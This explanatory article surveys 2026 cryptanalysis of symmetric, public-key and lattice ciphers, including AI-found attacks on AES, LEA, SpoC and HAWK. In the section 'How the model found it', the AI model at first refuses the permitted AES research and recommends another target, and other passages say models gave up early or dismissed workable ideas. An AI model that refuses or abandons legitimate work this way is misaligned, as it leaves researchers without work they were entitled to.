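For each promising pair of plaintexts, the older attack tried 2<sup>24</sup> combinations of key bytes. The attacker had to guess one byte near the end of the cipher because an S-box lay between it and the values in the table, and this guess multiplied the number of combinations by 256. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* describes how the model eliminated that guess.

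The trick works because the S-box follows a formula. AES treats bytes as a number system with 256 elements, in which every byte except zero has a reciprocal. The S-box takes the reciprocal of a byte, applies a linear map and adds a constant. When the attacker XORs two of the values worked out from the ciphertexts, the unknown key byte cancels. Undoing the linear map and taking a reciprocal then gives a number *g* that satisfies

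*g* = *s*²/*d* + *s*

where *d* is a difference that the attacker can compute in advance, and *s* is an unknown byte from inside the cipher. The attacker gets 255 such equations, all with the same *s*. Subtracting one *g* from another removes the *s* at the end, and dividing one of those differences by another removes the *s*². What remains depends only on the values of *d*, so the attacker can look it up without guessing anything more. Mathematicians call functions of this form Möbius transformations, and the model named its method the Möbius Bridge.

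In practice the attacker doesn't know which *g* goes with which *d*, so the fingerprint has to combine all 255 values in a way that doesn't depend on their order. The obvious way to compute it took about 2<sup>19</sup> table lookups each time, which cancelled the whole saving. The model found shortcuts that cut this to about 2<sup>8.6</sup>. The attack now takes 2<sup>89.3</sup> to 2<sup>91.4</sup> operations, depending on how one counts, and is roughly 200 to 800 times faster than before.

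### What the speed-up is worth

The attack still needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen plaintexts. If the embassy's cipher machine encrypted a trillion blocks a second, all chosen by the rival and under one key, it would take more than a trillion years to produce them. Nasr and Carlini say the attack's overall complexity has not improved, because the data was always the largest part of it. They also give a version that balances data, time and memory, which reduces the largest of the three from 2<sup>99</sup> to 2<sup>96.3</sup>, a factor of about 6.5.

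Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, questioned even the speed-up on his blog Cryptography Engineering, because an attack that nobody can run is only theoretical. The timings in the AES paper partly address his doubt. Nasr and Carlini timed the two operations that the attack repeats most, in both the old and new methods, and used the results to estimate the total times. The new attack came out about 360 times faster than the older one as published, and about 115 times faster than the older one with the model's other optimisations added. They also ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all 50 keys they tried. On real seven-round AES-128, they had to supply the right pair of plaintexts and the one table entry that mattered, and it again recovered all 50 keys. The speed-up is therefore probably real, but the attack is still too slow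 for any rival to use.

### How the model found it

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an unusually candid account of how this happened. A researcher built a program that let the model, Claude Mythos Preview, propose ideas and test them experimentally. The first runs ended in refusals, in which the model's output described AES as "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and recommended a different target.

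The researcher wrote back that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model then rewrote the program around it to search for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. When asked for an attack on seven, it worked for about three days with only three more substantive prompts, including an instruction not to switch ciphers and a reminder that "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The idea for the Möbius Bridge came next, followed by several days of refinement. In total the model produced about a billion output tokens (word fragments), which cost roughly $100,000.

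Two researchers who were not cryptography specialists then spent nearly a month checking the result. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that people had also chosen the target and built the system.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same early pessimism. Models gave up on a route when earlier papers called it blocked, even if those papers had ruled out only one version of it. The researchers added a separate AI agent to challenge such conclusions. A model's report that it found no flaw in AES is therefore weak evidence that none exists. A state could also afford to repeat the search, since $100 million would pay for a thousand of this size.

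In response to the result, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) concedes that the same consultant's earlier article, *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, considered only neural networks trained on ciphertext and was wrong to claim that AI would not affect the mathematics.

### LEA, Serpent and the results since July

The same model made more progress against LEA, a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of plaintexts and 2<sup>86</sup> operations, so it was only theoretical. Anthropic reports an attack that needs fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> encrypted plaintexts and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also reports a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher that competed with AES to become the standard. Earlier attacks on 6 rounds needed more than 2<sup>70</sup>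 pairs and 2<sup>90</sup> decryptions.

In July, Anthropic had not yet published full papers on either attack, and it was still working out why some LEA keys are harder to recover than others. But anyone can check a working attack by picking a random key and seeing whether the program finds it. LEA still has 11 rounds beyond the 13 attacked, though its users can no longer assume that an attack on 13 rounds would take too much computation to carry out.

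In November Liu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, reported AI attacks on AES-128 used as a component of a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint. They found two inputs with the same fingerprint on a seven-round version in about nine seconds on a laptop. Previous practical attacks of this type had reached only six rounds. The attacker in this setting knows the AES key and can choose it, so the method cannot recover a secret key or decrypt a message. Using the AI models cost under $1,000 for all 13 results in the paper, which also cover the hash function Keccak, and anyone can download some of those models.

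The closest AI has come to a full break is against SpoC, a cipher that also detects tampering and never became a deployed standard. Two Claude models independently found a way to recover the entire 128-bit key of the full design with only two queries. In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), Schneier called this line of work early but "definitely something to watch". As of early December, no AI attack that recovers keys from a full, widely used symmetric cipher appears to be public.

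This pattern should worry a government that relies on a cipher it designed itself. AES-128, which had already been studied for decades, lost little of its safety margin, whereas LEA and SpoC, which fewer people had studied, lost margin quickly. A secret cipher may have had very little outside study.

### Whether a muddle is safe

Green expects symmetric ciphers to remain secure because their designers deliberately make them messy. They lack the tidy structure that public-key methods depend on, so an AI has less to exploit. If an AI does make progress against them, Green hopes designers will use AI to build stronger ciphers.

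Cipher designers can prove less than they aim for. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, showed that any pattern of differences between two plaintexts must affect at least 25 S-boxes over four rounds. Each of those S-boxes produces the output difference the attacker needs with a probability of at most 1 in 64, so the whole pattern holds with a probability of at most 2<sup>−150</sup>. Since there are only 2<sup>128</sup> possible blocks, this defeats the simplest kind of differential attack. The proof gives no such guarantee against methods that nobody has thought of.

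The designers built the S-box from reciprocals because that gives strong, provable resistance to differential attacks, but the Möbius Bridge exploits the simple algebraic structure of reciprocals. Nasr and Carlini argue that the trick cannot remove a second key byte, because every other unknown byte passes through at least one mixing step, which destroys the relation the trick depends on.

Defenders can also add rounds. Serpent's 32 rounds gave it a larger safety margin than AES, according to the encyclopedia article *Serpent (cipher)*, but AES won the competition because it was faster. A ministry sending a few thousand cables a day would hardly notice if encryption took twice as long. But extra rounds cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded. They also don't stop the "slide attacks" that Alex Biryukov and David Wagner described in 1999, which work against ciphers with identical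 rounds however many there are. AES avoids these attacks by using a different constant to derive each round's key.

### The margin that AES-256 keeps

In *The Doghouse*, a post mocking a product with a 49,152-bit key, Schneier saw no reason to use a symmetric key longer than 256 bits, but he was considering only attackers who try every key.

The known shortcuts for breaking AES-256 help little. Derbez and colleagues attacked 9 of its 14 rounds in about 2<sup>203</sup> operations, and a 2016 attack reaches 10 rounds. The best known attack on all 14 takes about 2<sup>254</sup> operations. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

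In 2009 Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich found an exception, an attack on the full AES-256 that takes only about 2<sup>99.5</sup> operations. It requires the victim to encrypt chosen texts under four keys that are related in a way the attacker has picked. The embassy's machine makes a fresh random key for each exchange, so the attack does not apply to it, but it might work against a badly designed device that derived its keys from one another.

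The Möbius Bridge saved fewer than ten bits, on a version of AES-128 with three rounds removed. Reducing AES-256 to 128-bit security would take about 13 savings of that size, all against the full 14 rounds. But a single advance can be much larger, and the data needed to attack 13 rounds of LEA fell by 68 bits at once. If an AI reduced the work of attacking full AES by as much, breaking AES-128 would take about 2<sup>58</sup> operations, which a machine testing 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would finish in under a second. Breaking AES-256 would still take about 2<sup>186</sup> operations.

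## Public-key encryption: why its structure invites shortcuts

A rival that breaks the public-key exchange gets the AES key, however long it is. Public-key methods also have a much worse security record than symmetric ciphers.

The designers of AES could scramble a message however they liked, as long as someone with the key could undo each step. A public-key method must let anyone scramble a message but only one person unscramble it. It therefore needs a trapdoor function, a one-way function that is easy to reverse with a secret called the trapdoor. The public key contains a disguised form of some regularity that the private key exploits. The designer can hide this regularity but can't remove it, because decryption depends on it.

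Few mathematical problems are suitable for public-key encryption. After fifty years of searching, cryptographers mostly rely on six families: factoring, discrete logarithms (including those on elliptic curves), error-correcting codes, lattices, systems of quadratic equations, and maps between elliptic curves.

### RSA with small numbers

Suppose the ministry picks the primes 5 and 11. It publishes their product, 55, along with an exponent, 3. The embassy wants to send the number 8, so it cubes 8 to get 512, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 17. The ministry raises 17 to the power 27, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 8.

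The 27 comes from the primes. Multiplying 5 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 40. If you raise any number below 55 to a power that is one more than a multiple of 40, then divide by 55, the remainder is the original number. Since 3 × 27 is 81, or twice 40 plus one, the second step undoes the first. Anyone who can factor 55 can find the 27. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime has about 300 digits. The ministry's arithmetic is still quick at that size, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes.

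In elliptic-curve cryptography, the secret is a count instead. A curve is the set of solutions, called points, to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, using remainders after division by a large prime. A rule defines how to add two points to get a third. The ministry adds a public point *P* to itself *k* times, publishes the result *Q* and keeps *k* secret. With repeated doubling, this takes only a few hundred steps, even if *k* has 77 digits. Working out *k* from *P* and *Q* is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

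### How factoring got easier

Factoring a 2,048-bit key by trial division would take more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> attempts. NIST rates such a key at only 112 bits of security because mathematicians have found far faster methods.

These methods build on Fermat's search for two squares. For example, the square root of 1,649 is a little under 41. Subtracting 1,649 from 41² leaves 32, and subtracting it from 43² leaves 200. Neither is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114 when divided by 1,649. So 114² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649, and 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1,649. Fermat's own method would have had to continue to 57². The newer methods collect numbers like 32 and 200 that have only small prime factors, since it is easy to see which of them multiply to a square.

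When *Scientific American* published a 129-digit RSA challenge in 1977, Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the number in 1994 in about eight months, using a method of this kind. The number field sieve, developed around 1990, is even faster for large numbers. It draws its numbers from two number systems at once, which keeps them smaller, so more of them split into small primes.

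RSA-250, which has 829 bits, appears to be the largest RSA challenge number with a published factorisation. Fabrice Boudot, Paul Zimmermann and colleagues factored it in February 2020 with the number field sieve, using about 2,700 core-years of computing. That would cost roughly half a million dollars at two cents per core-hour. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take on the order of a hundred billion times as much work, by the standard formula for the sieve's running time.

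Lengthening an RSA key adds much less security per bit than lengthening an AES key. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits raises the security level by only 16 bits, and matching AES-256 would take a key of 15,360 bits. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter. On a well-chosen curve, the best known attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, so a 256-bit curve gives 128 bits of security. Mathematicians found weak families of curves in the 1990s, but the general attack has hardly improved since Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985.

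In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody had. Anthropic had actually announced a theoretical weakness in variants of other methods.

### The period that Shor's algorithm finds

A quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves by finding a repeating pattern. Dividing successive powers of 12 by 55 leaves the remainders 12, 34, 23 and 1, then the same four again, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period, 12² leaves 34, and 34² leaves 1. So 34² − 1, which is 33 × 35, must be a multiple of 55. Neither 33 nor 35 is a multiple of 55, so each contains one of 55's two prime factors, 11 in 33 and 5 in 35. Some starting numbers fail, and the attacker then tries another.

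For a real key, the period usually has hundreds of digits, and no known method finds it quickly on an ordinary computer. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm starts with a superposition of a vast range of exponents and computes the remainder for all of them. Measuring the remainder leaves only the exponents that produce it. If the remainder is 34, these are 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, spaced one period apart. The machine then applies a Fourier transform, the same operation that separates a sound into its pitches, and the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal the spacing. Reading one of the exponents without this step would not help, because the starting point is random.

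On an elliptic curve, the attacker looks at *xP* + *yQ* for all pairs of numbers *x* and *y*. Since *Q* is *k* copies of *P* added together, the result stays the same when *x* rises by *k* and *y* falls by one. The period therefore contains *k*, the private key.

Grover's algorithm only halves the exponent in the number of steps because a key search has no repeating pattern to exploit. The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so longer keys barely help. RSA's designers could not have removed the repeating pattern, since the ministry's private exponent, 27, undoes the cubing used to encrypt only because powers repeat.

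### SIKE and Rainbow

SIKE was a candidate for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each side took a secret walk from one elliptic curve to another, along maps called isogenies, and published the curve where the walk ended. To compute a shared secret, each side also had to publish where its walk sent certain points.

In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those extra points to recover the private key. Their attack used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about gluing two elliptic curves into a surface. The attacker guesses one stretch of the walk and glues two curves accordingly. If the guess is right, the surface splits back into two curves, so the attacker can recover the walk piece by piece. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* reports that the lowest security setting fell in an hour on one processor core and the highest in less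 than a day. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* quotes a Queen's University statement in which Kani says his problem "had nothing to do with cryptography".

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists in NIST's post-quantum competition. Signing a message meant solving a system of quadratic equations that looked random. The signer could do this by using a secret arrangement of the variables that made the equations linear once some values were fixed. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover the key for the lowest security setting in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. His attack mainly improved on ones that specialists already knew, and it did not need a theorem from a distant area of mathematics.

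In early 2026, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, Bros and colleagues) lowered the estimated security of one setting of SNOVA, a related signature scheme, from 310 bits to about 181.

### Classic McEliece

Robert McEliece's 1978 encryption scheme had looked like the conservative choice. In the original version, the ministry picks a Goppa code, an error-correcting code with a fast method for repairing errors, and publishes a scrambled description of it as a large table of zeros and ones. The embassy encodes its message with the table and deliberately flips some of the bits. The ministry can repair the flipped bits, but a rival sees what appears to be a random code, and no fast repair method is known for random codes.

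Daniel Bernstein, a member of the team behind the modern version, Classic McEliece, argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2025) that its security had held up much better than any other post-quantum option's. *The McEliece Cryptosystem After Nearly Five Decades* (Jafarzade Mojaveri and Khosravi, July 2026) was more cautious. It reported that attackers had broken several compact variants and that the 1978 parameters had become too small, but that the underlying Goppa codes still resisted practical attack.

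*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) presented a fast test for telling a McEliece public key from a random table. The columns of a real key lie on a hidden curve. The test sets one column aside, finds polynomials that vanish to a certain order at all the others, and checks whether they also vanish at the one set aside. They always do for a real key but often do not for a random table, so repeating the test with other columns distinguishes the two.

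*A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) gives an estimate of 2<sup>114</sup> to 2<sup>124</sup> operations and 13 to 380 exabytes of storage for telling a Classic McEliece public key from a random one. That is fewer operations than the 2<sup>151</sup> to 2<sup>287</sup> needed for the best general method of decrypting a message. But recognising a public key does not reveal the private key, and the designers had never claimed that their public keys look random. Ghoshal and colleagues also outlined a decryption attack, but they did not prove that it works or run it in full on the kind of code Classic McEliece uses.

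Less than two weeks later, Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, proposed a way to turn the test into an attack on the private key. Apon (2026) replied in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* that this would take more than 2<sup>1,500</sup> operations on the largest keys. Vedenev changed the method in October and says that Apon's objection no longer applies. The November version estimates that the attack takes 2<sup>90</sup> to 2<sup>101</sup> bit operations, not counting memory access. The attack also solved three public challenge keys, two of them previously unsolved. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, separately estimates a higher 2<sup>127</sup> to 2<sup>145</sup>, but for every set of parameters this is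 still below the security level that NIST's categories require.

These figures are far lower than the claim of 2<sup>610</sup> operations that the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026) was answering as recently as June. NIST counts about 2<sup>15</sup> bit operations for each AES key tested, so the imaginary machine that tries 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second does about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> bit operations a second. Ignoring memory requirements, it would finish 2<sup>90</sup> operations in about ten hours and 2<sup>101</sup> in two and a half years. Accounting for memory would lengthen these times, probably by a great deal, and both estimates rest on assumptions that nobody has tested on a full-size key. There is no practical break yet, but if either estimate is right, the scheme has lost most of the safety margin that recommended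 it.

According to AI Frontiers, the August paper acknowledged AI help, but the original idea was human. Ivezic reports that the idea came from a failed attempt at private information retrieval, which lets people look up a database record without revealing which one they want. The researchers then used OpenAI's Codex to check the results, reduce the estimated computing requirements, draft some proofs and write experiments. AI contributed more directly to a related method, which Saarinen found through AI experiments and describes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). The method recovered five old challenge keys, three of them within minutes on a laptop, though these used parameters unlike those of Classic McEliece.

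### SQIsign

Like SIKE, the signature scheme SQIsign uses isogenies, but it does not publish the extra points that made SIKE breakable. It also uses the mathematics of the SIKE attack to run faster. NIST kept it in the competition in May 2026 but called its security assumptions "relatively novel", in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

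Two months later, one of its designers found a faster algorithm for the problem behind it. The best earlier attack took about *p*<sup>1/2</sup> steps, where *p* is a large prime that sets the size of the problem. Wesolowski (2026), in *The supersingular isogeny problem in time and memory $p^{1/3+o(1)}$*, reduced the exponent to one third, under a plausible assumption about random integers. For a 250-bit prime, the formula gives about 2<sup>83</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>125</sup>, but this leaves out a large amount of extra work, and the method also needs an enormous amount of memory. Udovenko (2026), in *Solving the supersingular isogeny problem*, got an exponent of two fifths without the assumption.

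Mamah (2026), in *Concrete Security Assessment of Isogeny-based Cryptography with the new Isogeny-Path algorithm*, found that Wesolowski's attack does not beat the older one with any practical amount of memory. For now, SQIsign has lost a theoretical guarantee more than actual security. But the exponent had seemed settled, and SQIsign's designers had used it to choose key sizes.

### How often public-key methods fall

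| Method | Proposed | Record against ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1977 | Keys had to grow, but no practical attack on 2,048 bits |
| Merkle–Hellman encryption | 1978 | Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982 |
| McEliece | 1978 | Original parameters too small, and much lower attack estimates in 2026 |
| Elliptic curves | 1985 | Some weak families, but well-chosen curves hold |
| Rainbow | 2005 | Lowest setting broken in 2022 |
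| SIKE | 2011 | Broken in 2022 |
| SQIsign | 2020 | Faster attack in theory in 2026 |
| HAWK signatures | 2022 | Withdrawn in 2026 after an AI found an attack |

The table leaves out many obscure failures. By Bernstein's count in 2023, attackers had broken 48 percent of the 69 submissions that entered NIST's first round in 2017, and 36 percent of those that NIST's experts picked for the second round. He counted a submission as broken if its weakest setting was easier to attack than AES-128. Many of these breaks were therefore not practical, but they still show that expert review was a poor filter.

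A scheme's age is not a reliable guide to its security either. Rainbow lasted 17 years before it was broken and SIKE lasted 11, but relatively few people had worked on them. RSA and elliptic curves have had far more scrutiny, including from people hoping to steal money. Even so, RSA has survived partly because its users could move to longer keys.

### Would an AI find more shortcuts?

A theorem about gluing curves broke SIKE, and the idea behind the McEliece attack came from database privacy. An AI that has read nearly all published mathematics might notice many more such connections. Saarinen points out that AI companies train their models on the whole public archive of cryptography papers, and that mathematics suits training that rewards answers a computer can check. AI Frontiers adds that any one branch of post-quantum cryptography may have only a few hundred researchers, so AI could greatly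 increase the work that goes into attacking it.

That argument is good for SIKE-like schemes, because motivated attackers had never studied much of the relevant mathematics. It is weaker for RSA, because number theorists have studied factoring for centuries and have already used ideas from distant fields, including the number systems behind the sieve. In 2021 the respected cryptographer Claus Schnorr claimed a much faster classical attack on RSA, but Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026) notes that others found a flaw within weeks.

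But a long period without progress can end abruptly. For certain finite fields, the basic speed of the best discrete-logarithm algorithms had not improved since 1984. In 2013 Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Antoine Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a much faster one, which made systems that relied on those fields unsafe. Their method does not work on ordinary elliptic curves or on RSA.

One crude rule gives something that has survived *t* years a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving *s* more. RSA has survived 49 years, so its chance of lasting another ten would be 83 percent. If AI did ten years' worth of research in each of those years, the chance would fall to 33 percent. Neither estimate is very reliable, since extra research achieves nothing if no shortcut exists. But they show why RSA's decades of resistance are weaker evidence of security against an adversary that does research much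 faster than we have.

For secrets that must last thirty years, RSA and elliptic curves are inadequate anyway because of Shor's algorithm. Ivezic therefore recommends combining two post-quantum families, as the privacy company Mullvad does with Classic McEliece and ML-KEM, so that a rival who recorded the exchange would need a shortcut for each.

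## Lattice encryption: the new standards and the attacks AI has found

The embassy's cable relies on ML-KEM for its AES key and ML-DSA for its signature, two standards whose security depends on lattices. Cryptographers chose lattices because they are fast, have been studied for about thirty years and come with unusually strong theorems. In 2026 AI found an attack that ended one lattice signature scheme's candidacy, and then a theoretical weakness in the kind of lattice that both standards use.

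### Grids and short vectors

Adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of the arrows (3, 1) and (−1, 3) produces a regular grid of points in the plane, called a lattice. The arrows (16, 22) and (9, 13) generate exactly the same points, although this isn't obvious from looking at them. Someone who has only the longer pair can recover (3, 1) by subtracting five times the second arrow from three times the first. In two dimensions, a method from the eighteenth century finds such combinations in a few steps.

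Nobody has published a fast method for finding short vectors in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions. The best published methods collect a huge number of lattice vectors and subtract them from one another to get shorter ones. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026), a survey of what would follow from a quantum breakthrough against lattices, puts the running time at about 2<sup>0.292*d*</sup> in *d* dimensions, so every extra hundred dimensions multiplies the work by about 600 million. A quantum computer reduces that multiplier only to about 54 million. Shor's algorithm, which finds hidden repeating patterns, doesn't help because a lattice's pattern is already public and the secret is which of its vectors are short.

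### Equations with small errors

In 2005 Oded Regev based an encryption method on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose the ministry's private key is *x* = 3 and *y* = 7. It publishes three equations, keeping only remainders after division by 101:

14*x* + 25*y* ≈ 16
60*x* + 9*y* ≈ 40
33*x* + 82*y* ≈ 68

The exact right-hand sides would be 15, 41 and 67, but the ministry has moved each up or down by 1 at random. Without these errors, anyone could eliminate *x* from two of the equations and solve for *y*, as in school algebra. To eliminate *x*, a rival multiplies the first equation by 60 and the second by 14, then subtracts. The subtraction also combines the two enlarged errors into an error of 74, so the rival gets the wrong answer, *y* = 91.

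To send one bit, the embassy adds up a random selection of the equations. The first and third give 47*x* + 6*y* ≈ 84. The embassy would leave the 84 alone to send a 0, but here it is sending a 1, so it adds 50, about half of 101, and gets 33. The ministry works out 47*x* + 6*y* with its private key, gets 82, and subtracts that from 33, which leaves 52. Since 52 is close to 50, the bit is 1. For a 0, the result would have been 2.

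A rival could break this toy version by trying all 10,201 possible keys or by solving a lattice problem. Each possible set of error-free right-hand sides is a point in three dimensions, and these points, together with all those reached by adding multiples of 101 to any coordinate, form a lattice. The lattice point nearest the published point (16, 40, 68) is (15, 41, 67), and finding it is enough to recover the key.

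### How ML-KEM agrees on a key

ML-KEM-1024 has 1,024 unknowns instead of two, and a modulus of 3,329 instead of 101. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The ministry picks random coefficients, a private key made of small numbers, and small errors. It publishes the right-hand sides and a short seed from which anyone can regenerate the coefficients.
2. The embassy picks a random 256-bit number. It combines the equations using small random multipliers, adds errors of its own, and adds half the modulus wherever a bit of its number is 1. The result is the sealed package.
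3. The ministry subtracts what its private key predicts, rounds away the errors and recovers the 256-bit number.
4. Both sides put the number through a hash function to get their shared secret.

The ministry also checks the package. The embassy derives its multipliers and errors from the 256-bit number, so the ministry can rebuild the package and compare it with the one it received. Without this check, a rival could send slightly altered packages, watch which ones failed, and learn the private key piece by piece.

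### The structure that makes it fast

An ordinary table of coefficients for 1,024 equations in 1,024 unknowns would hold more than a million numbers, but ML-KEM-1024 needs only 4,096. It divides the table into 16 square blocks, and the first column of each block determines the rest. Each new column shifts the previous one down a place and moves the last number to the top with its sign reversed, so (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) becomes (−*d*, *a*, *b*, *c*). Computers can also multiply by such blocks much faster than by random ones.

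A lattice built from these blocks is called a module lattice. Its degree *n* is the width of a block, which is always 256 in ML-KEM. Its rank *k* is the number of blocks along each side of the table, which is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level.

Unstructured lattices lack this pattern. FrodoKEM, which uses them, has a public key of 21,520 bytes at its highest security level, compared with 1,568 for ML-KEM-1024. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI accepts FrodoKEM as a conservative alternative. The extra 20 kilobytes would matter far less to an embassy than to a company that handles billions of web connections.

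The drawback of the pattern is that it gives a module lattice symmetries that a random lattice lacks. Until recently this seemed to matter little. Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure.

### What the theorems guarantee at real sizes

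Regev proved a theorem like Ajtai's for learning with errors: anyone who could solve random instances of the problem could also, with a quantum computer, find fairly short vectors in every lattice. Later researchers proved versions for ordinary computers and for module lattices. These theorems are a good reason to trust the design, but like Ajtai's, they don't show that finding such vectors is hard even in the hardest lattices. The module version also covers only module lattices, so it doesn't rule out attacks that exploit their structure.

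The theorems also don't determine how large a key should be. If a proof lost a factor equal to the tenth power of the number of unknowns, the loss with 1,024 unknowns would be 2<sup>100</sup>, which would remove most of the guarantee. ML-KEM also uses smaller errors and fewer equations than the theorems require. Its designers therefore chose its key sizes by estimating the computing resources needed for the best known attacks. Fernandez points out that such estimates are not lower bounds for other attacks.

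### A symmetry that the designers of HAWK had missed

HAWK was a candidate for a compact lattice signature. It disguises the simplest lattice, the square grid of points with whole-number coordinates. In two dimensions, the arrows (5, 2) and (2, 1) generate that grid. A HAWK-style public key would hide the arrows and give only their squared lengths, 29 and 5, and a third number, 12, that depends on the angle between them. The rival has to find arrows that match those three numbers. This is easy in two dimensions, because subtracting twice the second arrow from the first gives an arrow of length 1, which is a side of one of the grid's squares. To break HAWK-512, the rival would have to solve the same problem in 1,024 dimensions.

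The Dutch cryptographers van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an extra symmetry of this lattice would at least halve HAWK's security in bits if an attacker could find one, but nobody had. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found one in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave advice on project management. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second agent found a way to use it.

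Straznickas and Weis describe the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK's private key consists of polynomials, and replacing *x* with −*x* in a polynomial reverses the sign of every odd power. The attacker wants to find how this replacement changes the private key. The change satisfies linear equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The solutions of those equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and the change is one of its shortest vectors. Once the attacker finds it, they can use van Gent and Pulles's method to compute a working signing key. Earlier attacks had tried only a different symmetry, which saves much less.

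| Version | Largest search before | Largest search after | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 211 dimensions | 129 dimensions | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 | 452 dimensions | 257 dimensions | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 dimensions | 513 dimensions | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

The costs in the first row are Anthropic's headline figures, and Straznickas and Weis give 2<sup>62</sup> as the starting point. The other rows count elementary logic operations, so they are not directly comparable with the first. The Hacker News (2026) reports the same figures for the full-size versions, taken from Anthropic's post on the NIST forum.

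The full attack on HAWK-256 takes a few hours on one 96-core server, so anyone with such a machine can check it. Attacking the larger versions still takes too much computation, and the amount needed still grows exponentially with key size. But HAWK-512 was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST estimates takes about 2<sup>143</sup> operations. Straznickas and Weis also give a less cautious estimate for HAWK-512 of about 2<sup>81</sup>. If memory is ignored, the imaginary key-testing machine would need about 300 years for 2<sup>108</sup> operations, but only about a minute for 2<sup>81</sup>.

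The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the announcement. They confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs, and said that doubling the parameters would make HAWK uncompetitive. The attack does not affect Falcon, the related scheme that NIST is turning into a standard.

How much credit the AI deserves is debatable. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Daan van Gent says that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the harder part is finding the right direction. A human reached similar results later the same week. Matthew Green agreed on Cryptography Engineering that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, but he found this more worrying, since AI is good at using known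 tools thoroughly. Green's point seems more important for defenders, because experts had reviewed HAWK in two rounds and missed a modest step that anyone could have found by looking hard enough.

### Two quantum attacks that did not work

HAWK relied on a different problem from ML-KEM. Two researchers have claimed quantum attacks on learning with errors itself, and neither claim has held up.

On 10 April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of the problem. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step, and Chen withdrew the claim eight days later. Another researcher proposed a repair in 2025, but it depends on extra information that an attacker would not obviously have. Daniel Apon disputed earlier versions of the repair. Fernandez calculates that even a correct version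 of the algorithm would not break keys of any size in use.

The second claim came from Daniel Simon, whose 1994 quantum algorithm inspired Shor's. In a draft dated 31 July, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), he attacked a problem that Regev had linked to lattices two decades earlier. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many samples, each a superposition of two numbers, *x* and *x* + *s*. The gap *s* is the same in every sample, but *x* varies at random. Measuring a sample gives one of the two numbers, which reveals nothing about *s*.

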